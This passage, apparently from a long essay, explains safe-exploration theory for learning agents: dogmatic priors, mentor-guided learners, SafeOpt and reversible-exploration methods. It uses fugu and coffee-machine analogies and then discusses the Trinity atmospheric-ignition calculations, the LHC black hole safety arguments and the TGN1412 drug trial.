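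Cohen, Catt and Hutter consider such behaviour reasonable, given what happens to agents that keep exploring. It is clearly reasonable in this example, since the tenant gives up a chance of less than 1 per cent and her prior is sensible. But an agent with a different prior can stop exploring when it has strong reasons to continue.

### Priors that prevent learning

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, construct a prior that can keep an agent from taking even one exploratory action. They start with an ordinary prior, which spreads its probability over all the environments under consideration, and choose any habit that a program can carry out, such as never touching the switches on a coffee machine. They then add an environment that behaves exactly as the ordinary prior predicts while the agent keeps to the habit, but gives only rewards of 0 once the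 agent breaks it.

The new prior gives the special environment a weight of 1/(1 + ε) and the ordinary prior the remaining ε/(1 + ε). With ε = 0.01, these weights are 100/101 and 1/101. The tenant expects a reward of 0 from flipping a switch in the special environment and at most 1 otherwise, so the expected value of flipping is at most 1/101. If she expects more than 0.01 from her usual coffee, on the same scale from 0 to 1, she leaves the switches alone.

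Experience doesn't correct the tenant, because while she keeps to her habit, the special environment and the ordinary prior make the same predictions, and nothing she sees can change their weights. Leike and Hutter call this a *dogmatic prior*, because fear of hell makes the agent conform to an arbitrary ideology. The prior still gives every environment in the class some probability. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to other classes of environments by giving each environment a twin that punishes any departure from the habit, and putting much more weight on the twin than on the original.

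A flatmate who only predicts is much better protected. If he gives the right forecaster a starting weight of 1/101, the guarantee for combined forecasts limits his extra loss to log₂ 101, about 6.7 bits, however long the series lasts. Whatever he predicts, each new cup gives him evidence against the wrong forecasters. The tenant sees only the results of her own actions, and her prior keeps her from taking any action that could produce evidence against it.

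Such priors are artificial, and Leike and Hutter say that we should regard the programming languages behind them as unnatural. But it is hard to find a rule that excludes them. Requiring that each language can run the other's programs with a short interpreter is not enough. In the language behind the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01, an interpreter for the original language needs only seven bits, and the interpreter in the other direction adds little beyond a description of the habit and of ε. Any such rule must also start from some original language, which brings back the problem of choosing one.

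The dogmatic prior works only because the agent believes in traps. If every environment it considers is ergodic, no departure from the habit can lead to permanent punishment. Leike and Hutter note that in such environments a Bayes-optimal agent becomes strongly asymptotically optimal if the future depends only on the current state and action and the agent looks further and further ahead. In simple prediction tasks, an agent that cares only about the next reward is also immune to the dogmatic prior, since threats about later rewards don't deter it.

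The usual remedy is to add exploration. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), for example, recommends Thompson sampling. Exploration frees the agent from its prior but also exposes it to any traps that exist. Leike and Hutter warn that BayesExp, an agent that explores enough to be weakly asymptotically optimal, has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. The dogmatic tenant would be right to leave the switches alone if touching one of them would electrocute her, and she can't find out whether it would by keeping to her usual routine.

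## Learning about dangerous actions without trying them

A diner who can't safely learn about fugu by eating it can ask someone who knows, compare it with dishes she has already eaten, test it on something other than herself, or rely on what earlier generations found out. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* lists another group of methods, which make an agent more cautious by penalising risk or limiting how much its rewards may vary. These methods change how the diner acts on her beliefs, but she learns nothing new about fugu from them.

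### Letting a mentor explore

A *mentor* is an advisor, human or otherwise, whom a learner can ask to choose an action. Cohen, Catt and Hutter propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves all its exploring to a mentor. At each step, Mentee either takes the action with the highest expected reward or lets the mentor act. The mentor need not be an expert, but we have to trust it not to cause a disaster.

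Mentee has one probability distribution over the environments it might be in and another over the policies its mentor might be following. It is more likely to defer when it expects the mentor's next actions to change these distributions a lot. It considers periods of one step, two steps and so on, because some facts emerge only after several actions in a row.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, Mentee's probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero, as does any amount by which the mentor's value exceeds Mentee's. The proofs assume that a program can compute the environment's probabilities, that Mentee's list of possible mentor policies includes the true one, and that Mentee doesn't become more and more far-sighted.

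Both results hold because Mentee has only a finite number of bits to learn. If its probability of deferring kept returning to some fixed level, it would eventually learn more than that number. Once it has almost nothing left to learn from the mentor, it can predict accurately how well the mentor's policy would do, and it won't stay with a plan that does worse.

Mentee was tested on a 10 × 10 grid. Some cells had dispensers, which gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. Each cell also had a 20 per cent chance of holding a trap, which gave a reward of −30 at every step after the agent entered it. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee deferred to the mentor on 6.7 per cent of steps. It earned more on average than the mentor, and more than Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling, which explored until they fell into traps.

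Like asymptotic optimality, this guarantee covers only what is still available from Mentee's current position, so it holds even if Mentee has eaten poisonous fugu. Cohen, Catt and Hutter acknowledge that only the exploration is safe. A mistaken belief can still destroy Mentee when it acts on its own.

Mentee also doesn't treat the mentor's avoidance of fugu as evidence that fugu is dangerous, because its beliefs about the environment are independent of its beliefs about the mentor. Suppose a diner who follows Mentee's rules starts out 99 per cent sure that fugu is safe, and her mentor orders oysters a thousand times. She becomes very good at predicting his order, but she is still 99 per cent sure that fugu is safe, and she orders it as soon as she chooses for herself. In the grid experiment, Mentee avoided this mistake because its prior gave every unseen cell a 1/4 chance of holding a trap.

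### Learning from what the mentor avoids

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) treats an advisor's choices as evidence about the environment. Each of the learner's hypotheses describes both how the environment works and how the advisor behaves in it. Under every hypothesis, the advisor must be *sane*, meaning that it never takes an action that reduces the value available in the long run. It must also, in every situation, take a long-run optimal action with a probability greater than some fixed ε to count as sane.

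Suppose the diner considers the safe world and the deadly world equally likely, and ε is 0.1. A sane advisor orders fugu more than 10 per cent of the time in the safe world and never in the deadly one, so if he orders it even once, she knows it is safe. If he orders oysters 44 times in a row, the probability that fugu is safe falls below 1 per cent, because 0.9⁴⁴ is about 0.0097. Without an advisor, her regret over T meals could be as large as T/2. With one, she can learn which world she is in from a fixed number of meals, without anyone eating bad fugu.

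Kosoy's learner uses a form of Thompson sampling with a safeguard. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action under every remaining hypothesis. If not, it lets the advisor act. It drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold, with a small risk of dropping the true one.

Let γ be the number a reward's value is multiplied by for each step of delay, and let h = 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead the learner looks. Kosoy proves that total regret grows no faster than h^(3/4) and the number of delegations no faster than about h^(1/4). If the learner looks 16 times as far ahead, the bound on regret is only 8 times as high and the bound on delegations roughly doubles. The learner can also do much better than its advisor, who may rarely choose the best action.

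These results require finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions, and the learner must fix in advance how far ahead it looks. The worst-case bound grows slightly faster than N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses, so multiplying the number of hypotheses by 100 multiplies the bound by more than 1,000.

The sanity condition is demanding too. If the advisor sometimes orders deadly fugu, the diner may conclude that it is safe, eat it and die. If he avoids good fugu out of habit, she may conclude that it is deadly and never eat the better meal.

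### How rarely a learner can ask

A mentor's time is valuable, so a learner should ask for help less often over time. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) examines when this is safe. In each of T rounds, the learner sees an input and either chooses an action or asks the mentor, who shows it the right one. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the learner's overall chance of survival is the product of these probabilities for the actions taken. Its regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus its own. The learner never sees the probabilities, so it learns only from the mentor's answers.

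They also assume *local generalization*, which means that advice about one input is nearly as good for a similar one. If x and x′ are two inputs, then using the mentor's action for x′ when the input is x changes the probability of survival in that round by at most

L × (distance between x and x′)

for some constant L.

Even so, they prove that if the share of rounds in which a learner asks the mentor goes to zero, its worst-case expected regret goes to 1 as T grows. This means there are problems in which the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe even though the mentor is perfectly safe.

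Suppose a diner chooses between two dishes every day for a million days, and the sea temperature determines which one is safe. The temperature range is divided into 10,000 equally likely bands, and a separate coin toss decided the safe dish for each band. If L = 1 and the whole range is one unit of distance, the wrong dish can carry a risk of 1 in 20,000 at the middle of a band, falling to zero at its edges, for an average of 1 in 40,000.

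If the diner asks only 100 times, she learns the safe dish for at most 1 per cent of the bands. For the others she can only guess, so she eats the wrong dish about 495,000 times. Her chance of surviving is about 4 in a million, although no single meal carries a risk above 1 in 20,000. A mentor who knows the safe dish for every band is certain to survive.

The learner can avoid this result if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. For example, the mentor might order fugu whenever the sea is colder than some fixed temperature. The diner doesn't know that temperature, but each answer from the mentor rules out many possible values.

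Plaut and his co-authors measure simplicity in two ways. The *VC dimension* of a class is the largest number of inputs for which its policies can produce every possible pattern of actions. It is 1 for the temperature rule, because no such rule orders fugu on a warm day and oysters on a colder one. The *Littlestone dimension* is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible predictor by choosing the inputs one at a time. It is infinite for the temperature rule, because the adversary can keep choosing temperatures between the warmest known fugu day and the coldest known oyster day.

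Their positive result requires either a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension and inputs that aren't too concentrated. Under the second condition, no set of inputs can be more than 1/σ times as probable as it would be if all inputs were equally likely. With two actions, inputs described by n numbers and a class of dimension d, the expected regret is at most a constant times

(dL/σ) × T^(−1/(2n+1)) × log T

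and the expected number of questions is at most a constant times

T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) × ((d/σ) log T + Dⁿ)

where D is the largest distance between any two inputs seen. (For a finite Littlestone dimension, σ drops out.) A standard extension covers more than two actions.

The learner weights each policy in the class by how well it has matched the mentor's answers, then picks a policy at random according to these weights. In some rounds, chosen at random, it asks the mentor what to do and updates the weights, which keeps mistakes rare. It also asks whenever the mentor hasn't recommended the proposed action for any sufficiently similar input, which makes each remaining mistake nearly harmless. With one-dimensional inputs and a million rounds, "sufficiently similar" means within a distance of 1/10,000.

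The total risk falls as the number of rounds, T, grows because the learner is given T in advance and requires closer similarity from the first round when T is larger.

Some assumption about similarity is necessary. If any departure from the mentor's action were fatal, the learner would have to avoid every mistake, which Plaut and colleagues prove is impossible in general, even for a class with finite VC dimension. The guarantee also compares the learner only with its mentor, so it is of little use if the mentor is reckless.

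### When actions change what comes next

In the 2024 model, the learner's only aim is to avoid catastrophe. The paper ends with the question of whether a learner can also earn high rewards when its actions have irreversible effects, while asking for help less and less often. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) shows that it can, under similar assumptions.

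They define regret by letting the mentor and the learner start in the same state and act separately for T steps. If the learner falls into a trap that the mentor would have avoided, it therefore loses by comparison at every later step. This is much stricter than the comparison in Mentee's guarantee. They prove that regret and the expected number of questions both grow no faster than about

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

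apart from constants and a logarithm. The set of possible states can be infinite, and the learner starts with no knowledge of the environment. It does need to know the class of policies to which the mentor's belongs, and that class must meet one of the two conditions from the 2024 paper. Local generalization must also hold for the probabilities of moving from one state to the next.

The proof uses the small risk of catastrophe to show that the loss of reward is also small. If the total chance that the learner's mistakes take it off the mentor's course is at most δ, its expected reward at each step is lower by at most about δ, and its total loss over T steps is at most about Tδ. Since δ shrinks as T grows, the average loss per step goes to zero.

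The rates are slow when describing a state takes many numbers. The table below shows only the powers of T, without the constants, so it shows how the bounds grow but not how often a real learner would ask.

| Numbers that describe each input or state | Share of a million rounds with a question, 2024 bound | Share of a million rounds with a question, 2025 bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 3 | 37% | 18% |
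| 10 | 72% | 53% |

The 2025 paper describes its bounds as "only barely sublinear" for large n and says the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. One reason is that the learner has to ask its mentor questions across the whole space of states. Plaut and colleagues suggest that giving the learner a set of examples at the start could help considerably.

Another difficulty is that the learner must measure similarity perfectly. The paper gives the example of spots on an X-ray. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm usually carry a similar risk of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good measure would have to treat the two as very different. Someone who judges by appearance might similarly think that fugu, a poisonous pufferfish, is as safe as other white fish.

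### Growing a set of safe options

A searcher without a mentor can still use similarity if she knows one safe option and there is some warning of danger. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) developed the SafeOpt algorithm for such cases in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. SafeOpt looks for the option with the highest value but tries never to test one whose value is below a safety threshold. They tested it on film recommendations and therapeutic electrical stimulation of the spinal cord.

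Suppose a dial controls the boiler of an old coffee machine. Each dial position has a value, and the boiler bursts at any position whose value is below 3. Moving the dial one step changes the value by at most 2. The tenant knows these rules and knows that position 3 is safe, but she can learn the values in the table only by testing positions.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
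|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

She tests position 3 and gets a 6. Positions 2 and 4 must then be worth at least 4, so they are safe, but positions 1 and 5 could be worth as little as 2. Next she tests position 4 and gets a 7, which proves that positions 5 and 6 are safe. Testing position 2 gives a 5, which proves that position 1 is safe too.

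Position 6 is worth 4, so position 7 could be worth 2, and no other result can rule that out. The safe set stops growing at positions 1 to 6, so she settles on position 4. She never finds out that position 10 is better, because the dangerous position 7 lies between it and the safe set. She would have stopped at the same place even if position 7 had been worth a harmless 4, because she still couldn't have proved it safe.

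Real measurements are noisy, so SafeOpt uses a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives each option an estimated value and a margin of error. SafeOpt counts an option as safe only if the estimate minus the margin of error is high enough. Among the safe options, it considers those that might still be the best and those whose results might show that more options are safe, then tests the most uncertain of these.

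Sui and his co-authors prove that SafeOpt approaches the best option *reachable* from the starting set, which can be much worse than the best safe option. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) describes an experiment in which two later versions of SafeOpt could not reach the true optimum. A rival method did better than both once all three started with enough known safe options. More starting points help because one may lie beyond the gap, as position 9 would for the tenant, but someone has to know beforehand that they are safe.

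The tenant also has to know how steep the function can be. If she allows for a change of up to 4 points per step, she can't conclude from a value of 6 at position 3 that either neighbour is safe, so she never leaves that position. If she wrongly assumes that the value changes by at most 1 point per step, she concludes from the 7 at position 4 that position 7 is worth at least 4, so she tests it and the boiler bursts.

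*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) presents a version that takes its margins of error directly from the Gaussian process, so it doesn't need a separate limit on steepness. The paper applies this version to the controllers of small four-rotor aircraft. The method still relies on an assumption about steepness, because the Gaussian process needs a rule for how strongly the values of nearby options are related. If that rule implies a smoother function than the real one, the margins are too narrow and the search can still end in a crash.

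No version of this approach works if danger arrives without warning. For example, if a dish is delicious at every dose except the fatal one, the safe doses give the diner no low values to learn from.

### Keeping a way back

If the danger is getting stuck, a learner can explore only where it can get back. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, compare this to a skier who avoids a valley with no lift out of it. They call an exploration plan *δ-safe* if, whenever someone calls it off, the learner can return to its starting point with probability at least δ.

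The learner must be able to specify in advance one plan for returning. Suppose a driver knows that one of two roads leads out of a valley and the other ends at a cliff she can't see in time. There is a way home, but any plan for choosing a road gets her there with probability only 1/2.

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a δ-safe plan exists is NP-hard in general. Their algorithm uses a stricter test that is quick to compute. Every plan that passes is δ-safe, but some δ-safe plans fail. In one of their examples, the test made the risk look twice as high as it was.

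A simulated rover explored a map of a real area of Mars, 2 km by 1 km. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only slopes of up to 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater and be unable to leave. The table shows how much uncertainty about the terrain the rover removed in 15,000 steps, measured as a fall in entropy.

| Required chance of return | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|
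| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| None | 3,214 |

The rover with no safety requirement soon got stuck in a crater, so it learned less than the most cautious rover in the table. A rover that had to be certain of returning could not explore at all. These results cover only one area, but Moldovan and Abbeel found the same pattern in randomly generated grids, where safe explorers saw more of the map. Caution therefore need not reduce learning when a careless learner would soon be unable to explore.

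However, the required chance applies to each plan, and the algorithm makes a new plan after every step, with its current position as the new starting point, so the risks can add up. If a rover made 100 moves, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of cutting off its return, it would have only a 13 per cent chance of being able to retrace them all.

The rover also depends on information from a distance. It has a rough map from orbit and can measure the height of the ground ahead before driving onto it. The diner has no such information, so if she requires a 98 per cent chance of surviving, she may order fugu only if her prior probability that it is safe is already at least 98 per cent.

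*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) combines the ability to return with SafeOpt's use of similarity. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, visits a place only if it can infer from similar places that the place is safe, and if the learner can reach it and come back through safe places. On the tenant's dial, this rules out jumping from position 6 to position 8 if the dial has to pass through position 7.

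### Simulations and animal tests

A learner can make fatal mistakes in a simulation without doing any harm. Kosoy's work is for cases where training in a simulation isn't reliable, such as surgery or controlling a spacecraft, because the simulation may leave out some of the physical world's complexity. Plaut and his co-authors add that an agent with very general abilities will eventually meet situations that its training didn't include.

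In the discussion of *Winning is Hard*, one reader suggested animal experiments to find a food's LD50, the dose that kills half the animals. The reader also mentioned the Ames test, which uses bacteria to check whether a substance causes mutations, and wrote that pork is demonstrably safe but fugu may not be.

Tests like these assume that whatever harms people also harms the substitute. Suppose 10 per cent of unfamiliar dishes are deadly to people, and one in ten of those is harmless to mice. Suppose also that mice can eat anything that people can. If a mouse eats the dish and survives, the probability that it is deadly to people falls from 10 per cent to

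(0.1 × 0.1)/(0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1 per cent

Feeding the dish to a million more mice doesn't reduce the risk further, because the same poisons leave them all unharmed. A second kind of test that independently misses one deadly dish in ten would reduce it to about 0.1 per cent. Similarly, a million runs of one simulation can't reveal a danger that its designers left out, but a differently designed simulation might.

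The sample also has to resemble what the diner will eat. Whether fugu is safe depends on how the cook prepares it, so if a mouse survives eating from one plate, that is little evidence that a plate from another kitchen is safe.

### What earlier generations learned

Whpearson thought that people solve problems like the fugu one "poorly, in a patch work fashion", using information from their genes and culture. People avoid bitter foods, fear snakes and take care at heights because their ancestors needed these habits to survive. He pointed out that the ancestors acquired the habits by chance. Those without them were more likely to die, so somebody carried out the dangerous trials, and people today benefit without repeating them.

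He also argued that such knowledge can take the form of a preference. A diner who dislikes fugu is safe from it even if she doesn't know it is poisonous. Such preferences protect only against dangers that resemble past ones. A person can inherit a dislike of bitter plants, but not of a tasteless poison that nobody encountered before the last century.

Warnings can spread much faster through culture than through genes, and parents can explain dangers that their children have never seen. Cohen, Catt and Hutter suggest that researchers may need a theory of "parenting" for artificial agents, since children also need protection until they can judge which unknown things are too dangerous to investigate.

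Cultural warnings can also be wrong. Whpearson gave the example of the taboo against pork. He considered pork harmless, but thought that people who live under such a taboo might be foolish to test it themselves. Suppose permitted food is worth 1 at each meal, and pork is worth 1.1 if it is safe but kills the diner if it isn't. She should try it only if she is at least 91 per cent sure that it is safe, because 1/1.1 is about 0.91. She may therefore be right to obey the taboo even if she thinks that most such taboos are baseless.

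If everyone reasons this way, the taboo can last forever, since nobody who obeys it learns anything about pork. Likewise, the tenant with a dogmatic prior learns nothing about the switches if she never touches them. But if the diner's neighbours have eaten pork for generations and stayed healthy, she can learn from their meals, even though she would have been unwise to try pork first.

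## Real decisions about trials that could not be undone

The physicists who built the first nuclear bomb had no similar trials to learn from. At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might heat the air so much that nitrogen nuclei would fuse. If each fusion gave off enough heat to cause others, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. The physicists could not rely on a test explosion to find out, because nobody would have survived a bad result to learn from it.

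Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, describe how J. Robert Oppenheimer, the future scientific director of the bomb project, went to Chicago to consult Arthur Compton, an expert on how very hot air cools. Oppenheimer and Compton concluded that only further experiments could confirm that the air was safe. Hans Bethe, who headed the theory division at Los Alamos, estimated that a chain reaction was very unlikely, but nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

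The first nuclear test, codenamed Trinity, took place in July 1945. According to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), the physicist Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets hours beforehand on whether it would destroy the world. The organisers delayed the test by about 90 minutes that morning because of a storm. The delay made the weather less dangerous but gave them no new evidence about whether the explosion could ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere.

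### The safety factor for igniting the air

In 1946, Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the calculation in a secret report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. Two nitrogen nuclei that fuse release up to 17.7 MeV (million electronvolts) of energy. But the electrons in hot air give off X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. The burning can spread only if fusion produces energy faster than the X-rays carry it away, so the three physicists calculated

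safety factor = (rate of energy loss) / (rate of energy production)

at each temperature. A factor below 1 would mean that the air could burn.

Where they were uncertain, they chose the more dangerous assumption. In their most pessimistic version, every collision between two nitrogen nuclei causes a fusion that releases the full 17.7 MeV. Losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin shrank as the temperature rose, however, and Wiescher, in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*, quotes their "disquieting" finding that the safety factor was only about 1.6 just beyond 10 MeV. (Physicists also use this unit for temperature, and 10 MeV is about 116 billion degrees.)

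At that temperature, the air would burn if nitrogen fused just over 1.6 times as readily as they had assumed. Nuclear physicists have made larger errors. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, cite Castle Bravo, a 1954 bomb test in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out lithium-7's contribution. The fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died.

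The Trinity test was safe mainly because a bomb couldn't make the air hot enough. An explosion heats the surrounding air to a few million degrees, less than a ten-thousandth of the temperature at which the safety factor falls to 1.6. Heating a small pocket of air wouldn't have been enough either, because too much of the energy would have escaped. The 1946 report considers a sphere of air with a radius of 57 metres. Heating it to 10 MeV would take the complete fission of more than a million kilograms of bomb material, whereas Trinity's 20 kilotons came from the fission of roughly one kilogram. The gap is so large that an error of a factor of two in the fusion rate hardly matters.

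Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator in the early 1950s to measure such reactions. Alexander Zucker, a scientist who used it, later said that for security reasons nobody had told him directly why the data mattered. According to Wiescher and Langanke, the measurements showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than Teller and his colleagues had assumed. In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood calculated that the oceans couldn't burn either unless they contained twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as they do. Even then, igniting them would take a bomb of 20 million megatons, 400,000 times the yield of the largest bomb ever exploded.

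The physicists were right, but they went ahead with the Trinity test before anyone had made the measurement that Oppenheimer and Compton thought necessary. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller admitted in 1946 that their argument still lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Teller had told Fermi in October 1945 that the risk was greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because they had to extrapolate further from known facts. The accelerator later provided the missing measurement without endangering anyone, since it fuses only a few nuclei at a time.

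### Cosmic rays and dense stars

Whpearson gave the decision to switch on the Large Hadron Collider as an example of a modern fugu problem. The collider, at CERN near Geneva, smashes protons together at very high energies. According to some theories, these collisions can create microscopic black holes. Critics feared that one might settle inside the Earth and gradually swallow the planet.

Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, answered that the experiment had already taken place many times in nature. Roughly 250,000 cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, strike the Earth every second with energy at least equivalent to that of the collider's collisions. That makes more than 3 × 10²² since the planet formed. The collider's two main detectors were due to see about 2 × 10¹⁷ collisions, so the Earth has already been through the equivalent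 of the collider's whole programme more than 100,000 times.

But Ellis and his co-authors acknowledge an important difference between the two kinds of collision. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is nearly at rest, so whatever the collision creates keeps moving at enormous speed and may pass straight through the Earth. In the collider, two protons meet head-on, and what they create can be slow enough to remain on Earth.

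In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) dealt with this difference by supposing that the usual reasons for confidence were wrong. Physicists expect a microscopic black hole to evaporate through Hawking radiation within about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. Most of these black holes would start with an electric charge. If they kept it and did not evaporate, those made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun, and both have survived. A dangerous black hole would therefore have to lose its charge without evaporating. Charge loss and evaporation depend on similar quantum principles, so it is hard to see how one could work if the other failed.

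Giddings and Mangano then supposed that this happens anyway. In the theories that allow the collider to make black holes, gravity is unusually strong at short distances because space has extra dimensions. Let R be the distance beyond which gravity behaves normally.

- If R is below about 20 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), a black hole inside the Earth grows so slowly that the Sun dies first.
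- If R is above about 1.5 nanometres, cosmic rays would have made the same black holes in white dwarfs, which are burnt-out stars dense enough to stop them. The black holes would have destroyed these stars long ago, yet astronomers see white dwarfs more than a billion years old.

Every possible R falls under at least one of these cases, and values between 1.5 and 20 nanometres fall under both. Giddings and Mangano also assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest possible growth in the stars.

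The existence of old white dwarfs is better evidence of safety than the Earth's own survival. The Earth's record, like the diner's record of unfamiliar dishes, could only be good, because nobody would be here to read a bad one. If black holes were destroying white dwarfs, astronomers on an undamaged Earth would notice that the old ones were missing.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord and his co-authors objected that a safety argument gives the probability of a disaster only on the condition that the argument is sound. Let X mean that the disaster happens and A that the argument is sound. Then

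P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and that if it does, the disaster has a probability of 1 in 1,000. The total is

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

or about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so a more impressive figure in the report hardly helps. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a talk at Oxford in which Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for the collider. Replacing 10⁻⁹ with 10⁻⁴⁰ in the formula lowers the total from 1.001 in a million to 1.000 in a million.

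A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw isn't pessimistic, given an estimate cited by Ord and colleagues that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal came under the same scrutiny as the leading ones. Long arguments are especially vulnerable. An influential safety analysis for an earlier American collider, the RHIC, used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk from one kind of disaster below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3 per cent. The RHIC had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that its safety case had relied on the Earth's survival as evidence without allowing for the fact that only survivors can observe it. They corrected the argument and still found a risk below 10⁻¹² per year.

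For the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues worked backwards from an acceptable loss. With 6.5 billion people on Earth, a limit of 1,000 expected deaths allows a probability of disaster of at most

1,000 / (6.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁷

If the chance of a serious flaw is 1 in 10,000, the probability of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it "overly bold" to assume such a low figure without a substantive argument, and they counted only people alive at the time, not future generations.

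Their formula shows that 10⁻⁴⁰ can't be taken at face value, but not that the collider was dangerous. Even if Giddings and Mangano had made a mistake about white dwarfs, a disaster would still require a black hole to form, fail to evaporate, lose its charge and stay in the Earth. Ord and colleagues also point out that separate arguments reduce the risk further. Suppose the case for evaporation has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong and the case from dense stars independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The chance that both are wrong is then 10⁻⁷. If a disaster has a 1 per cent chance when both are wrong, the expected loss is 6.5 deaths, not 1,000.

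These numbers are only illustrations, and they assume independence, but people who share an office and training can make the same mistake. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) points out that CERN had presented its 2003 safety panel as independent but never described the 2008 group that way. Ellis and colleagues' report lists four of its five authors, including Mangano, at CERN's own theory division. Ord and colleagues recommend a "red team" whose job is to argue that the danger is real, which would have been an easy precaution here.

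Some critics thought the formula proved too much. Nobody can be certain that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, so should we forbid that too? Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible mechanism by which the pencil could do this, so *not* dropping it is just as likely to be fatal and the two risks cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and we should trust the report's one in a billion, the combined estimate is

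0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁷

which is still a hundred times the reported risk.

The collider has since run for years without harm. We would expect that whether the risk was one in ten million or 10⁻⁴⁰, so its safety record is almost no evidence of which estimate was better.

### One volunteer at a time

The first nuclear test or collider run exposes everyone to its risks, but a drug trial can begin with one person. On 13 March 2006, eight healthy men entered the first human trial of TGN1412, an antibody that acts on the immune system, at a hospital site in London. Six received the drug. Within about an hour they began having a violent immune reaction, and within 16 hours all six were critically ill.

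The researchers had tested TGN1412 on monkeys and started people on a fraction of the dose that seemed harmless to the animals. A subtle difference between the drug's target in monkeys and in people may explain why that dose still severely harmed the volunteers. Testing more monkeys wouldn't have revealed this problem, which also applies to testing fugu on mice.

Senn, in *Ethical and Practical Issues in Phase 1 Trials in Healthy Volunteers*, notes that the men didn't receive their doses simultaneously. But the gaps were too short for doctors to see one man's reaction before dosing the next. If a reaction takes 60 minutes to appear and doctors give a dose every 10 minutes, six people have had the drug before the first falls ill. With a dose every 25 minutes, three have had it, and with a two-hour gap, only one. In general, the number exposed is the time a reaction takes to appear divided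 by the gap between doses, rounded up.

Waiting between doses is most useful when a drug is dangerous to everyone, as TGN1412 was at the dose given in its trial. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a drug is toxic to everyone. Giving it to six people at once harms 0.06 people on average. Waiting after each dose and stopping at the first reaction harms only 0.01, and the researchers learn just as much about whether the drug is toxic. If each person instead has a separate 1 per cent chance of a bad reaction, stopping at the first one reduces the average only from 0.06 to about 0.059.

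After the trial, a group of experts under Gordon Duff recommended giving the first dose of such drugs to only one person, then waiting long enough for any reaction to develop before dosing anyone else. The group also said it may be better to test drugs that affect the immune system first in patients with the disease than in healthy volunteers, according to CORDIS's *experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*. PharmaTimes' *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials* lists this sequential dosing among the recommendations the group kept in its final report.

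The search theorems don't account for this precaution, because in Wolpert and Macready's framework six tests count as six whether they take place together or a day apart. Waiting a day after each dose would have taken five days and probably spared five of the volunteers. It wouldn't have protected the first man, though, and it wouldn't work for a drug whose harm takes years to appear.

### When to forbid a trial

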